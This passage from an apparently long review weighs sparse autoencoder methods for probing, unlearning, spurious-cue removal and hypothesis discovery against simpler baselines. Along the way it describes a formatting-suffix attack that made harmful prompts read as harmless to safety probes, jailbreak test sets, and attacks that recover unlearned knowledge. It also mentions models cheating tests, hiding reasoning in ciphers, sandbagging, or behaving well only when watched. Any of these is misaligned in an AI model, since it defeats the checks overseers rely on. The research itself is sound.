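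The second dataset mixed human writing with text by ChatGPT. A feature with an AUROC of 0.82 on this task fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, which led the researchers to notice a flaw in the dataset, where the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Here too, a simple method gave the same clue. When the researchers ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the tokens it scored highest were punctuation.

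These matches overturned Kantamneni and Engels's own earlier verdict. After a two-week research sprint, they had written up the work under a title that answered the question of what SAE probing is good for with "Absolutely something!" *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains why they changed their minds. SAE probes had seemed to win on some noisy datasets when the researchers took the best test score among several probes, which rewards luck. When they chose by validation score instead, they could no longer tell in advance which method would win. Neel Nanda had suggested the general-text check on the logistic regression probe as a sanity check, and its success surprised them. They add that the SAE route was considerably easier in practice, because the labels already exist on Neuronpedia, and that their substitute would probably fail where the flaw is only the second or third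 most important pattern in the data. Nobody has measured how much time the existing labels save, but that saving may be the best remaining case for them.

### Anthropic's more favourable note

The third reversal concerned an earlier result from Anthropic. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained probes to recognise prompts about bioweapons. They trained on prompts written by a language model and tested on several other sets. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) instead of its value at the last token. With this method, feature probes did as well as probes on raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic sets, though not on a set written by people. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, the feature probe reached an AUROC of 0.96,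 compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation probe.

They max-pooled the raw activations too, which looks fair but handicaps the baseline. A single position in x has no particular meaning, so its highest value over a prompt is not a useful summary. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger opponent, an attention-pooled probe, which learns which tokens matter:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), with aₜ = softmax(xₜ·q)

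The vector q sets the weight aₜ on each token t, the weights sum to 1, and v is the classifier. On 60 datasets, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baseline 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling raised that to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use attention pooling. Pooling therefore explains much of Anthropic's advantage, though perhaps not all of it, because Kantamneni and colleagues could not rerun Anthropic's bioweapons test without its data.

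Those experiments do not overturn another result from Bricken and colleagues. One feature that pushed their probe towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting. They wrote three suffixes of that kind, such as a request for an abstract of at most 150 words, and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Their feature probe classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless, and the probe on raw activations, which used no features, failed just as badly. Suffixes derived from the raw activations, mostly polite thanks, worked far less well. So a description of a feature led to a working attack on a different classifier, which is a downstream task. The baseline was again weak, because they looked for raw-activation suffixes by inspecting single activation positions, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues later ran the whole probe over general text. Bricken and colleagues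 presented all of this as preliminary.

### Harmful requests and unseen jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a similar test from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. It is not fully independent evidence, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects. They tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in a user's request, even when the request used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals. This task matters to companies that run chatbots. They expected SAE probes to do worse than ordinary linear probes on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data.

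The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, with harmless ones from Alpaca. It also included harmful requests disguised using four jailbreaks, including two role-playing prompts and a string of machine-optimised gibberish, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The unfamiliar set held 3,850 examples from other sources, with two jailbreaks and two kinds of harmful-looking harmless prompts that were absent from the training set.

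On Gemma-2-9B, the dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but did worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what was predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of x scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, which suggests that the SAEs lose information that matters mainly when conditions change.

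The baseline was so close to perfect that the experiment could at most have shown SAEs matching it. The researchers also helped the dense probe by correcting flaws in the data for every method. Early on, for example, a question-mark feature was one of the best at separating the classes, because only the harmless set contained questions. A dense probe trained on the uncorrected data would presumably have picked up such flaws and done worse on the unfamiliar set.

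Nevertheless, the team decided to pause fundamental research on SAEs for the time being but keep them as one tool among others. The harmful-intent result alone would not have persuaded them to do this. They also cited Kantamneni and colleagues, the AxBench results and a failed attempt at unlearning, and they reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat baselines.

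### Why the features fell short

Smith and colleagues could not say which of several explanations is right. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. It may be such a combination, but the SAEs may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. Or the SAEs may represent misleading patterns as well as the true ones, in which case making the probe sparse would not favour the true ones.

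Later work with artificial data partly separates these explanations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses synthetic activations whose true features are known in advance, and the probes have to detect those features, so a perfect SAE would score close to 1. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression reached 0.974. This gap can't be explained by the target concepts being too complicated, so today's SAEs do fail to learn some concepts properly. However, the probes were trained on labels for well over a million activations, while the SAEs were trained without labels.

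The gap also appears with images. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier has an F1 of 0.998 on a small photo collection, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of SAE features. This evidence is weaker because the classifier was scored on its training data and the two methods did not receive equal supervision.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that dense probes can fail too. When a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the concepts' directions overlap. A probe that correctly classifies every combination of concepts in its training data can then misclassify a new one. The paper proposes keeping a dictionary but replacing the SAE's one-step encoder with a separate search for the few active entries behind each activation. In its small synthetic example, this method recovers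 the underlying variables and an SAE does not.

SAE probes have also done well in a deployed product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes that find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to a Japanese company's AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so it trained on synthetic ones and tested on real ones. SAE probes generalised better to the real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier work: a larger shift between training and test data, a smaller dictionary, much text in Japanese, and a task that classifies single tokens instead of whole prompts. On English alone, the SAE probes had no advantage. A small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the job matched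 them on one measure of recall and beat them on the other. The SAE probes therefore improved on other probes but not on the best simple alternative, and the case for using them rested on how little it takes to add further detectors later.

### Marks and Nanda on what the test can show

The DeepMind post set off an exchange on X, which Marks copied into the post's comments. Nanda argued that people had hoped SAEs would break a model's activations down completely into crisp concepts, and that if they had, probes built on those concepts should have generalised better.

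Marks disagreed with that last step. He expected that even a perfect SAE might give sparse probes no real advantage over dense ones. In his view, the experiment tests a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That could be false however good SAEs are, and he saw only weak reasons to believe it beforehand. He argued that the failure, if it is evidence against anything, is evidence against interpretability as a whole on this kind of task. He also said he was disappointed with how his colleagues had been choosing their tasks.

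Nanda replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons for the change of course, along with failures on other tasks and known defects of SAEs. He still argued that detecting harmful intent is something people care about, and that if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come a close second, but a large gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts. He agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

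Both are partly right because they are asking different questions. Nanda's reading is enough to decide whether to use SAE features for a detector, and for most detectors the answer is no. But these experiments provide little evidence about whether a particular feature and its label are true of the model. Another commenter under the post pointed out that the model may represent harm slightly differently from the benchmark, so an SAE that captured the model's version faithfully would score lower. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the labels humans assigned.

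Marks described a version of the experiment that he would consider fair, in which a person reads the features' labels and decides which features a probe may use. The selection then depends partly on human understanding, which a rule that keeps the k largest gaps does not use. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues comes close to this, with o1 in the person's place. It covered three tasks, and its gains were small and uneven.

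### Where interpretability might have an edge

Most probing contests are poor tests by the principles Marks later set out for choosing tasks. Ordinary training needs inputs and a way to judge the model's outputs on them, and the labelled examples in these contests provide both. Marks does not count a probe as interpretability if it is used only as a classifier, because using it that way requires no understanding of the model.

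He looks for tasks where one of the two is missing for a reason that more effort can't easily fix. Sometimes nobody can judge the outputs. For example, a model might write code that cheats its tests too subtly for a reviewer to notice, reason in a private cipher, or state something that it represents internally as false. He still asks for strong baselines in these cases, because in all the work he knew of on telling true statements from false ones, asking the model with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong baseline.

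In other cases the developer can't get the right inputs, as with the pneumonia X-rays that all came from one hospital. A model may also behave well until it is certain that no one is testing it, so no test can distinguish it from a well-behaved one. Or a model may do badly on a task, and the developer has to decide whether it lacked the ability or held back.

Goodfire's case fits this description better than the 113 datasets do, because privacy kept the real messages out of training. It is also where SAE probes did best against other probes. But nobody there relied on the features' labels, so the case supports Marks's advice about where to look more than it supports any finding about the model.

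People still disagree about how common such obstacles are. In the comments, Marks guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated, and that most of it comes from overseeing a model's reasoning without data that isolates the part in question. Nanda thought that most of the good uses of SAEs so far were in discovery. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, takes a similar view and distinguishes acting on known concepts from finding unknown ones. Another participant doubted that Marks's obstacle would come up much in practice, since a developer willing to spend heavily on interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

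## Removing knowledge or an unwanted cue

Developers sometimes want to remove something from a model, such as hazardous knowledge or a classifier's reliance on a cue it should ignore. Findings about the model's internals ought to help by pointing to the part to remove.

Removal succeeds if the target ability falls while the others stay, so researchers have to measure both. A model that answers every question with gibberish has lost its knowledge of dangerous biology, but also everything else it knew. Most methods have a setting for how hard they push, and pushing harder usually removes more of the target and does more damage elsewhere. Plotting the target ability against the other abilities at each setting gives a curve for each method. One method is clearly better than another if it does less damage at every level of forgetting. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much damage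 the developer will accept.

### Suppressing biology features

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small chat models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B, unlearn hazardous biology. They targeted WMDP-bio, 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Gemma-2B answered 44% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. To test only answers the model knew, they put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept the 172 questions that Gemma-2B got right every time.

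Even those 172 questions don't all measure knowledge of biology. When the researchers left out the question and showed only the answer options, the model still picked the right one on 39 of them, whatever order the options were in. The longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP-bio questions, so a model can gain marks by picking the longest one.

To check for side effects, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and human aging from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. They also measured the added loss, meaning how much worse the model became at predicting 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text.

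The researchers counted how often each feature fired on a "forget" collection of texts related to bioweapons and on a "retain" collection from Wikipedia. They discarded every feature that fired on more than a small share of the retain tokens, for example 1%, and kept the ones that fired most often on the forget texts. This procedure never uses a feature's label. They then overwrote a chosen feature's value with a fixed negative number, but only when the feature fired. Setting the value to zero instead had almost no effect.

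They also studied a single feature, which fires on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. One WMDP-bio question asks what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and the feature fires mainly on the correct option, which mentions selective pressure. With the feature set to 0, Gemma-2B still gave that option a probability above 0.99. Between −10 and −15 the probability began to fall, and by about −20 the model gave more than 0.99 to a wrong option. Accuracy on the unrelated questions held steady down to a value of −30. One might expect a model that had lost the knowledge to guess rather than give a confident wrong answer, and Farrell and colleagues were unsure which outcome is more desirable.

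They then clamped other, randomly chosen features that fired on the same question. Some had no effect, and some removed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only biology-related features removed the answer without much damage elsewhere. This suggests that a feature's apparent meaning matters, though the evidence comes from one question.

### The comparison with RMU

Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma-2-2B and compared the results with those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU, an established method that needs no SAE, trains the model further so that its activations become scrambled on forget texts but stay the same on Wikipedia text.

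The SAE method removed about as much knowledge as RMU. It reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but increased loss on web text less. This difference may arise because the chosen features rarely fire on ordinary prose, so the method leaves the model's predictions on most web text unchanged. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening with them would have to improve a great deal before this approach could match RMU.

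Each feature has an encoder that detects biology text and a direction that determines how the activations change, and either could have contributed. If only detection matters, a large push in any direction would work, because it would disrupt the model whenever biology came up. Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping the encoders and swapping in the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma-2-2B, forgetting dropped substantially and the loss rose, so the directions mattered. In Gemma-2B, the random directions worked as well as the real ones, so the experiment supports a claim about when the features fire but not about what their directions do.

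RMU may work in a similarly crude way. Farrell and colleagues cite an analysis by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who found that removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations recovers a significant part of the lost knowledge.

Another limitation of the SAE method, which RMU does not share, is that it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. The knowledge is still in the model, so the method can only protect a model that users reach through a company's servers.

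### What later unlearning work changed

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned this experiment into a score for comparing SAEs. The suite has eight evaluations, which they ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. To compute the unlearning score, they try 16 combinations of retain threshold, number of features and clamping strength. They discard any combination that makes the model miss more than about 1% of the unrelated questions it originally got right, then report the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the rest. The score therefore covers the trade-off curve at only one strict limit on damage.

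The score ranks SAEs against each other, so a good score doesn't show that an SAE beats RMU. Karvonen and colleagues say that baselines outperform SAEs on several of the suite's tasks, which they kept for coverage. The score also depends on the SAE's layer. SAEs from the last layer they examined in each Gemma 2 model scored near zero at every size. Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets for the measurement to be meaningful.

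Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) gave a more optimistic reply in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They used the base version of Gemma-2-2B and chose features by comparing dangerous biology texts with safe ones, rather than with Wikipedia as Farrell and colleagues had done. Their first method, Clamp Prime, raises the level at which a feature counts as active, so the intervention triggers less often. Their second, Refusal Clamp, uses the biology features only as a trigger. When one fires strongly enough, the method sets a large negative value on a different feature, which GPT-4o had labelled as related to refusal.

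They combined forgetting and damage into one number. Retention R is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives, with a maximum of 1:

R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

score = R on MMLU × (1 − R on WMDP-bio)

For RMU, R on WMDP-bio is (0.315 − 0.25) / (0.586 − 0.25) = 0.19. MMLU accuracy didn't fall, so R on MMLU is 1 and the score is 0.81.

| Method | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Combined score |
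|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp leads by 0.016. It lowers WMDP-bio accuracy almost to chance, but it also removes about 12% of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU, while RMU removes none. A developer who mostly wants to keep the model useful would choose RMU.

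The comparison was also uneven because Khoriaty and colleagues trained RMU with Wikipedia as the text to preserve, which gave it no way to learn which biology was safe. They acknowledge that this probably inflates their own method's score slightly on subjects that touch on biology. They also attacked both methods by searching for text that would make the model give the forgotten answer. Both models kept producing gibberish, but Khoriaty and colleagues think their attack was too weak, because other researchers have broken established unlearning methods with more computing power.

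Refusal Clamp pushes a refusal feature far below zero. If the feature's label is right, this should make the model refuse less, but the method worked by making the model worse at biology questions. A large push in almost any direction might do that. The random-direction control from the earlier study would have helped to show whether the effect was specific to this feature.

More recent methods use SAE features to guide lasting changes to the model's weights. Wang, Li and colleagues do this in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, and they criticise earlier techniques, including SAE steering, as either hard to interpret or weak against adversarial prompts. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues change the weights in *CRISP* because, they argue, anyone who has the weights can bypass or reverse an edit made while the model runs.

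*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning* (Yamashita et al., 2025) examines the model's activations on the forgotten subject as well as its answers. It reports that methods that only suppress answers do not reliably change those activations in the intended way, while its own method does. It also reports that the model recalls less of the target in question answering, without significant damage to other knowledge. This kind of work addresses the complaint that the knowledge stays in the weights. The results suggest that the features help locate what to change, but they don't show that the features' labels are correct, because a feature can be a useful guide even if its label is wrong.

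### SHIFT

The same two-sided test applies to a classifier that relies on the wrong cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by detecting gender. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

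Their remedy, SHIFT, has four steps. They first find the SAE features that the classifier depends on. For each feature they estimate how much the classifier's loss m would change if the feature's value a became zero:

effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) × (0 − a)

The gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the feature, and the second factor is the size of the change. The underlying model, Pythia-70M, is small enough that they could use a more accurate version that combines gradients from ten points between a and zero. This left 67 features.

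In the second step, a person examines evidence about each feature, such as the texts that activate it most and the words whose probability changes most when it is removed. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task, including some that promote language associated with women. The third step sets those 55 features to zero. The optional last step retrains the classifier on the original, confounded data. This can recover some lost accuracy because the classifier can no longer use the gender cue as easily.

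| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy measures the unwanted ability, so its ideal value is 50%, which is chance. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on the group, out of four, where it does worst. The main baseline, the concept bottleneck, is a classifier trained only on how closely each biography matches a list of concepts.

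SHIFT with retraining nearly matches a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never saw. For the fifth row, the researchers used the balanced set's gender labels to pick the 55 features that contribute most to detecting gender. Choosing features by human judgement did as well on profession and gender accuracy, and better on the worst group, so the human interpretations of the features were informative. When the researchers tried the same procedure on individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and dropped that comparison.

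### Deleting the words instead

That table leaves out the simple baseline of deleting the gendered words, which Marks later learned works about as well as SHIFT. Most methods for removing a spurious cue need some data in which the cue and the label don't match. The task provided no such data, and the concept bottleneck was the only reasonable competitor he and his colleagues could find.

Word deletion suits biographies, but it would fail wherever a cue is spread across a whole text. Marks says SHIFT might fail there too, so this limitation may not be a reason to dismiss word deletion.

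Deleting the gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem, but Marks and colleagues presented SHIFT as a way to remove a cue without knowing in advance what it is. A person who reads the 67 features could learn that the classifier is tracking gender and then delete the words. The features would then deserve credit for identifying the cue, though not for removing it. The experiment didn't test this, because the people judging the features had created the confound themselves. Testing it would take a judge who doesn't know the cue, and a cue that isn't obvious from reading a few training examples.

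### Taking the person out of SHIFT

SAEBench includes an automated version of SHIFT called spurious correlation removal (SCR). It uses four pairs of professions with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews with sentiment as the cue. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − biased accuracy)

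With the profession accuracies from the SHIFT experiment, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

SCR has no human judge. It trains a probe on the gender labels and removes the features that contribute most to that probe, usually the top 20. Karvonen and colleagues chose this partly to avoid the cost and possible bias of a language-model judge, and they report that human and AI checks found that the selected features matched the intended concept. But SHIFT was designed to work without gender labels. A high SCR score is evidence that the dictionary separates gender from profession, but not that anyone could have found the gender features by reading their descriptions.

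SCR may not reliably measure dictionary quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its measures, though not the unlearning score. Because the true features in SynthSAEBench are known, he could build a perfect dictionary and compare it with 35 trained SAEs. With ten features removed, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. The rank correlation between SCR and how well an SAE matched the true features was +0.65 with ten features removed and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse when 500 were removed.

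One possible reason is that with a perfect dictionary, only one feature needs to be removed, and removing more damages the wanted signal. On Gemma-2-2B, a real model, the SCR score with ten features removed fell during training for two of four SAEs, as if training made them worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still scores SAEs with it.

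### Keeping regular expressions out of code

Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported a win for SAEs in stopping a language model from using regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text, in the code it wrote. The model tended to use them even when the prompt told it not to. The researchers suppressed the relevant SAE features only where they fired, so the rest of the code was largely unaffected.

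The conditions help explain the result. The target was a narrow habit that a few features could capture, whereas hazardous biology covers many topics. Instructions, usually the strongest simple baseline for steering, worked poorly against this habit. The developer also needed access to the model's activations and an SAE trained on them, which users of most commercial models don't have.

Regular expressions are also easy to spot in finished code. If any method were allowed, a developer could search each output for them and have the model try again, or fine-tune the model on examples that avoid them. Beating steering and prompting is therefore good evidence that the features control whether the model uses regular expressions, but weaker evidence that a developer needs the features to prevent it.

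## Finding concepts nobody had named

Steering, probing and unlearning all start from a concept that someone has already chosen, such as baseball, harmful requests or hazardous biology. In a position paper circulated in June 2025 and published in 2026, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are weakest on such tasks and much better at discovering unknown concepts. For example, someone who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can't train a probe for the answer, because they don't yet know what the probe should detect.

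"Unknown" here means that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, people understand surprise, but few could have said beforehand that it predicts clicks.

### Sorting the results

Peng and colleagues distinguish the tasks on which SAEs did badly, which take a concept as input, from the two main successes of SAEs, which produce one as output. One success is a method for generating hypotheses from text. The other is work by Lindsey and colleagues on a language model's internal steps. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began that line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme.

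The table adds two cases from the earlier sections that Peng and colleagues don't list.

| Task | Concept known beforehand? | SAEs against simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets | yes | no gain |
| Steering in AxBench | yes | far below prompting |
| Unlearning biology | yes | did not match RMU |
| Hypotheses about text | no | better |
| Planning a rhyme | no | confirmed by intervening, with no rival method cited |
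| Keeping regular expressions out of code | yes | better than prompting |
| Finding flaws in a dataset | no | a linear probe gave the same clue |

The last two rows don't fit the distinction. Peng and colleagues allow for one kind of exception, accepting that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts and citing the output-score filter for steering as progress. The dataset flaws are harder to reconcile with the distinction, because finding a flaw that nobody had suspected is a discovery.

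Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after these results were in, and Movva and Peng, who lead the position paper, had also led the work on hypotheses, so the fit to past results is weak evidence. But they also give a reason why the distinction should hold. Suppose a feature fires on only half of the headlines that express surprise. It would miss the other half if used as a detector, but it may still be good enough as a source of ideas, because a language model can read the headlines that activate it and propose "surprise". The researcher can then have every headline checked for surprise directly, without the feature. That check catches the feature's errors, whereas in probing and steering they count against the result.

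This argument applies only to the concepts that the SAE produces. If its dictionary has no feature for an important concept, no later check will show that the concept is missing.

Another possible explanation is that SAEs win at discovery mainly because nobody has tried hard enough to beat them there. Known-concept tasks have strong, well-understood baselines, while discovery tasks have fewer such baselines. Somebody did try to beat SAEs in the case of the dataset flaws, and the advantage went away. Comparing SAEs with good alternatives on new discovery tasks would help decide between the two explanations.

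### Scoring a discovery

A newly discovered concept can't be checked against a list of known answers. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used two tests that depend much less on taste than asking people whether a discovery seems interesting. They hid known answers in a dataset and counted how many their method recovered. They also tested whether each proposed concept predicted a real outcome, such as clicks, on texts the method had not seen.

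The HypotheSAEs method starts with a text embedding, a single list of numbers (here 1,536) that a model computes for a whole text. It then trains an SAE on the dataset's embeddings, so each feature fires on some of the texts.

Next they look for features that predict the outcome y. If Z is the table of feature values for every text, they choose the weights β that minimise

(1/N)·‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

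The first part is the prediction error over N texts. The second penalizes the size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They adjust λ until the number of non-zero weights equals the number of hypotheses they want.

The researchers use a language model only after this step. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names a concept that separates them. It does this several times per feature. GPT-4o mini then checks 100 strongly activating and 100 weakly activating texts for each proposed concept, and the researchers keep the concept with the highest F1 score. Finally, a language model marks which held-out texts contain the concept, and the researchers test whether those marks predict the outcome.

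The labelling step matters because the feature may predict the outcome when its label doesn't. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on that loss. Let S be the gap in the average outcome between texts with and without something. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts without the feature or without the concept)

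In an invented example, a feature fires on 10% of headlines, and those headlines win their comparisons 12 percentage points more often than the rest. If the label matches the feature with precision and recall of 0.95, δ is 0.05 / 0.9 = 0.056, so headlines that fit the label must win at least 6.4 points more often than those that don't. With precision and recall of 0.8, δ is 0.22, and the bound no longer guarantees a positive gap. The label might still predict well, but the held-out test is needed to find out.

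### What HypotheSAEs found

For the test with hidden answers, the researchers took 11,979 Wikipedia articles and 21,149 bills from the US Congress that people had sorted into narrow topics. They labeled a text positive if it belonged to one of the five most common topics (or, in a harder version for Wikipedia, one of fifteen). The method had to recover the topics using only the positive and negative labels. Its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than any baseline's.

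They also used three real datasets.

| Dataset | Outcome | Training and held-out examples | A hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines | which of two headlines for one article got the higher click rate | 8,800 and 4,400 | surprise or shock raises clicks |
| Yelp reviews | star rating from 1 to 5 | 200,000 and 10,000 | plans to return go with high ratings |
| Speeches in Congress, 2005–07 | speaker's party | 114,000 and 12,000 | criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy marks Democrats |

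HypotheSAEs produced 60 hypotheses, of which 45 were statistically significant. No baseline produced more than 24 significant ones. The baselines included topic models, which group texts by their vocabulary or embeddings, and direct prompting, in which a language model reads some positive and negative examples and guesses the difference. Direct prompting can't easily use a large dataset because a prompt holds only a few examples. Selecting directly from the embeddings, without an SAE, also did worse. HypotheSAEs was more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods based on language models, and cost about as much as a standard topic model.

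At the usual 5% level, chance would produce about three significant results in 60, so 45 is a strong result. The outcomes came from readers, diners and voters, with no language model involved. This comparison is fairer than most of the probing experiments because the baselines had the same task, and the SAE still outperformed them.

Statistical significance doesn't measure novelty. People who plan to return to a restaurant rate it highly, but we knew that without an SAE. Movva and colleagues say they found hypotheses on two of the datasets that earlier detailed analyses had missed, and human raters judged their hypotheses more helpful than the baselines'. These judgments still depend on taste, since somebody has to decide what is new and worth knowing.

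A hypothesis can also be significant when its label describes the feature incorrectly. For example, GPT-4o might label a feature that fires on headlines about rescued animals "mentions being surprised". If surprise predicts clicks, the hypothesis passes despite the wrong label. Movva and colleagues did find that labels that matched their features more closely also predicted outcomes better. But the held-out test checks a claim about headlines and readers, and it gives little evidence about what happens inside the embedding model.

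### From prediction to independent measurement

A concept can predict an outcome for an uninteresting reason. For example, one feature from the Congress speeches stood for North Dakota and its communities, and it could predict a speaker's party simply because of which party held the state's seats. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by making the selection step account for other variables the researcher specifies, such as the speaker's state. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on a separate collection of texts, then applies formal statistical tests to the texts of interest, so concepts aren't tested on the data they came from.

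Researchers have also applied the approach to the behaviour of AI systems, where the outcome is which model wrote a reply. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Grok 4 asked for more context more often than GPT-5 did, by 45.6, apparently in percentage points. Anyone can check this without the SAE by counting the replies that ask for more context. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda supervised the project after working on the DeepMind tests that led their team to pause SAE research, according to an earlier post about the project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*. Their move to this project fits Peng and colleagues' view of where SAEs are useful.

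In biology, an independent measurement could be a laboratory experiment. Peng and colleagues cite work by Adams and colleagues, who trained SAEs on models of protein sequences and found features that predict properties such as a protein's stability when heated. These features suggest hypotheses about how a protein's structure affects its function. A stronger test would be to make a protein with a change that the hypothesis predicts will improve its stability, then measure the result. Features might predict stability in existing proteins because those proteins share ancestry, but that would be a much less likely explanation for an engineered protein that withstands more heat.

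### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can test a discovery in chess by teaching it to someone. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract concepts from it that strong players didn't already use. They did not use an SAE, and nobody wrote labels for the concepts.

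They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so for each position the researchers had the line it preferred and some lines it rejected. They then looked for the sparsest direction v in the network's activations that separated them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

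Here z⁺ₜ denotes the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ denotes those for a rejected line. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers checked the method by running a similar procedure on concepts that people had already labelled. On held-out positions, the constraints held 99% of the time for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine.

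Most of the directions applied to only one position or were otherwise useless, so the researchers filtered them by whether a weaker program could learn them. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on a concept's positions. The researchers trained it to imitate AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on the concept's positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

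Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts for novelty. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and measured how well each set's activations could reconstruct the concept vector v. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always did better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones after both filters. Humans may still have used an idea that passes this test. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that humans play such moves, but think the new part may be a later queen sacrifice that works only because the pawn has moved.

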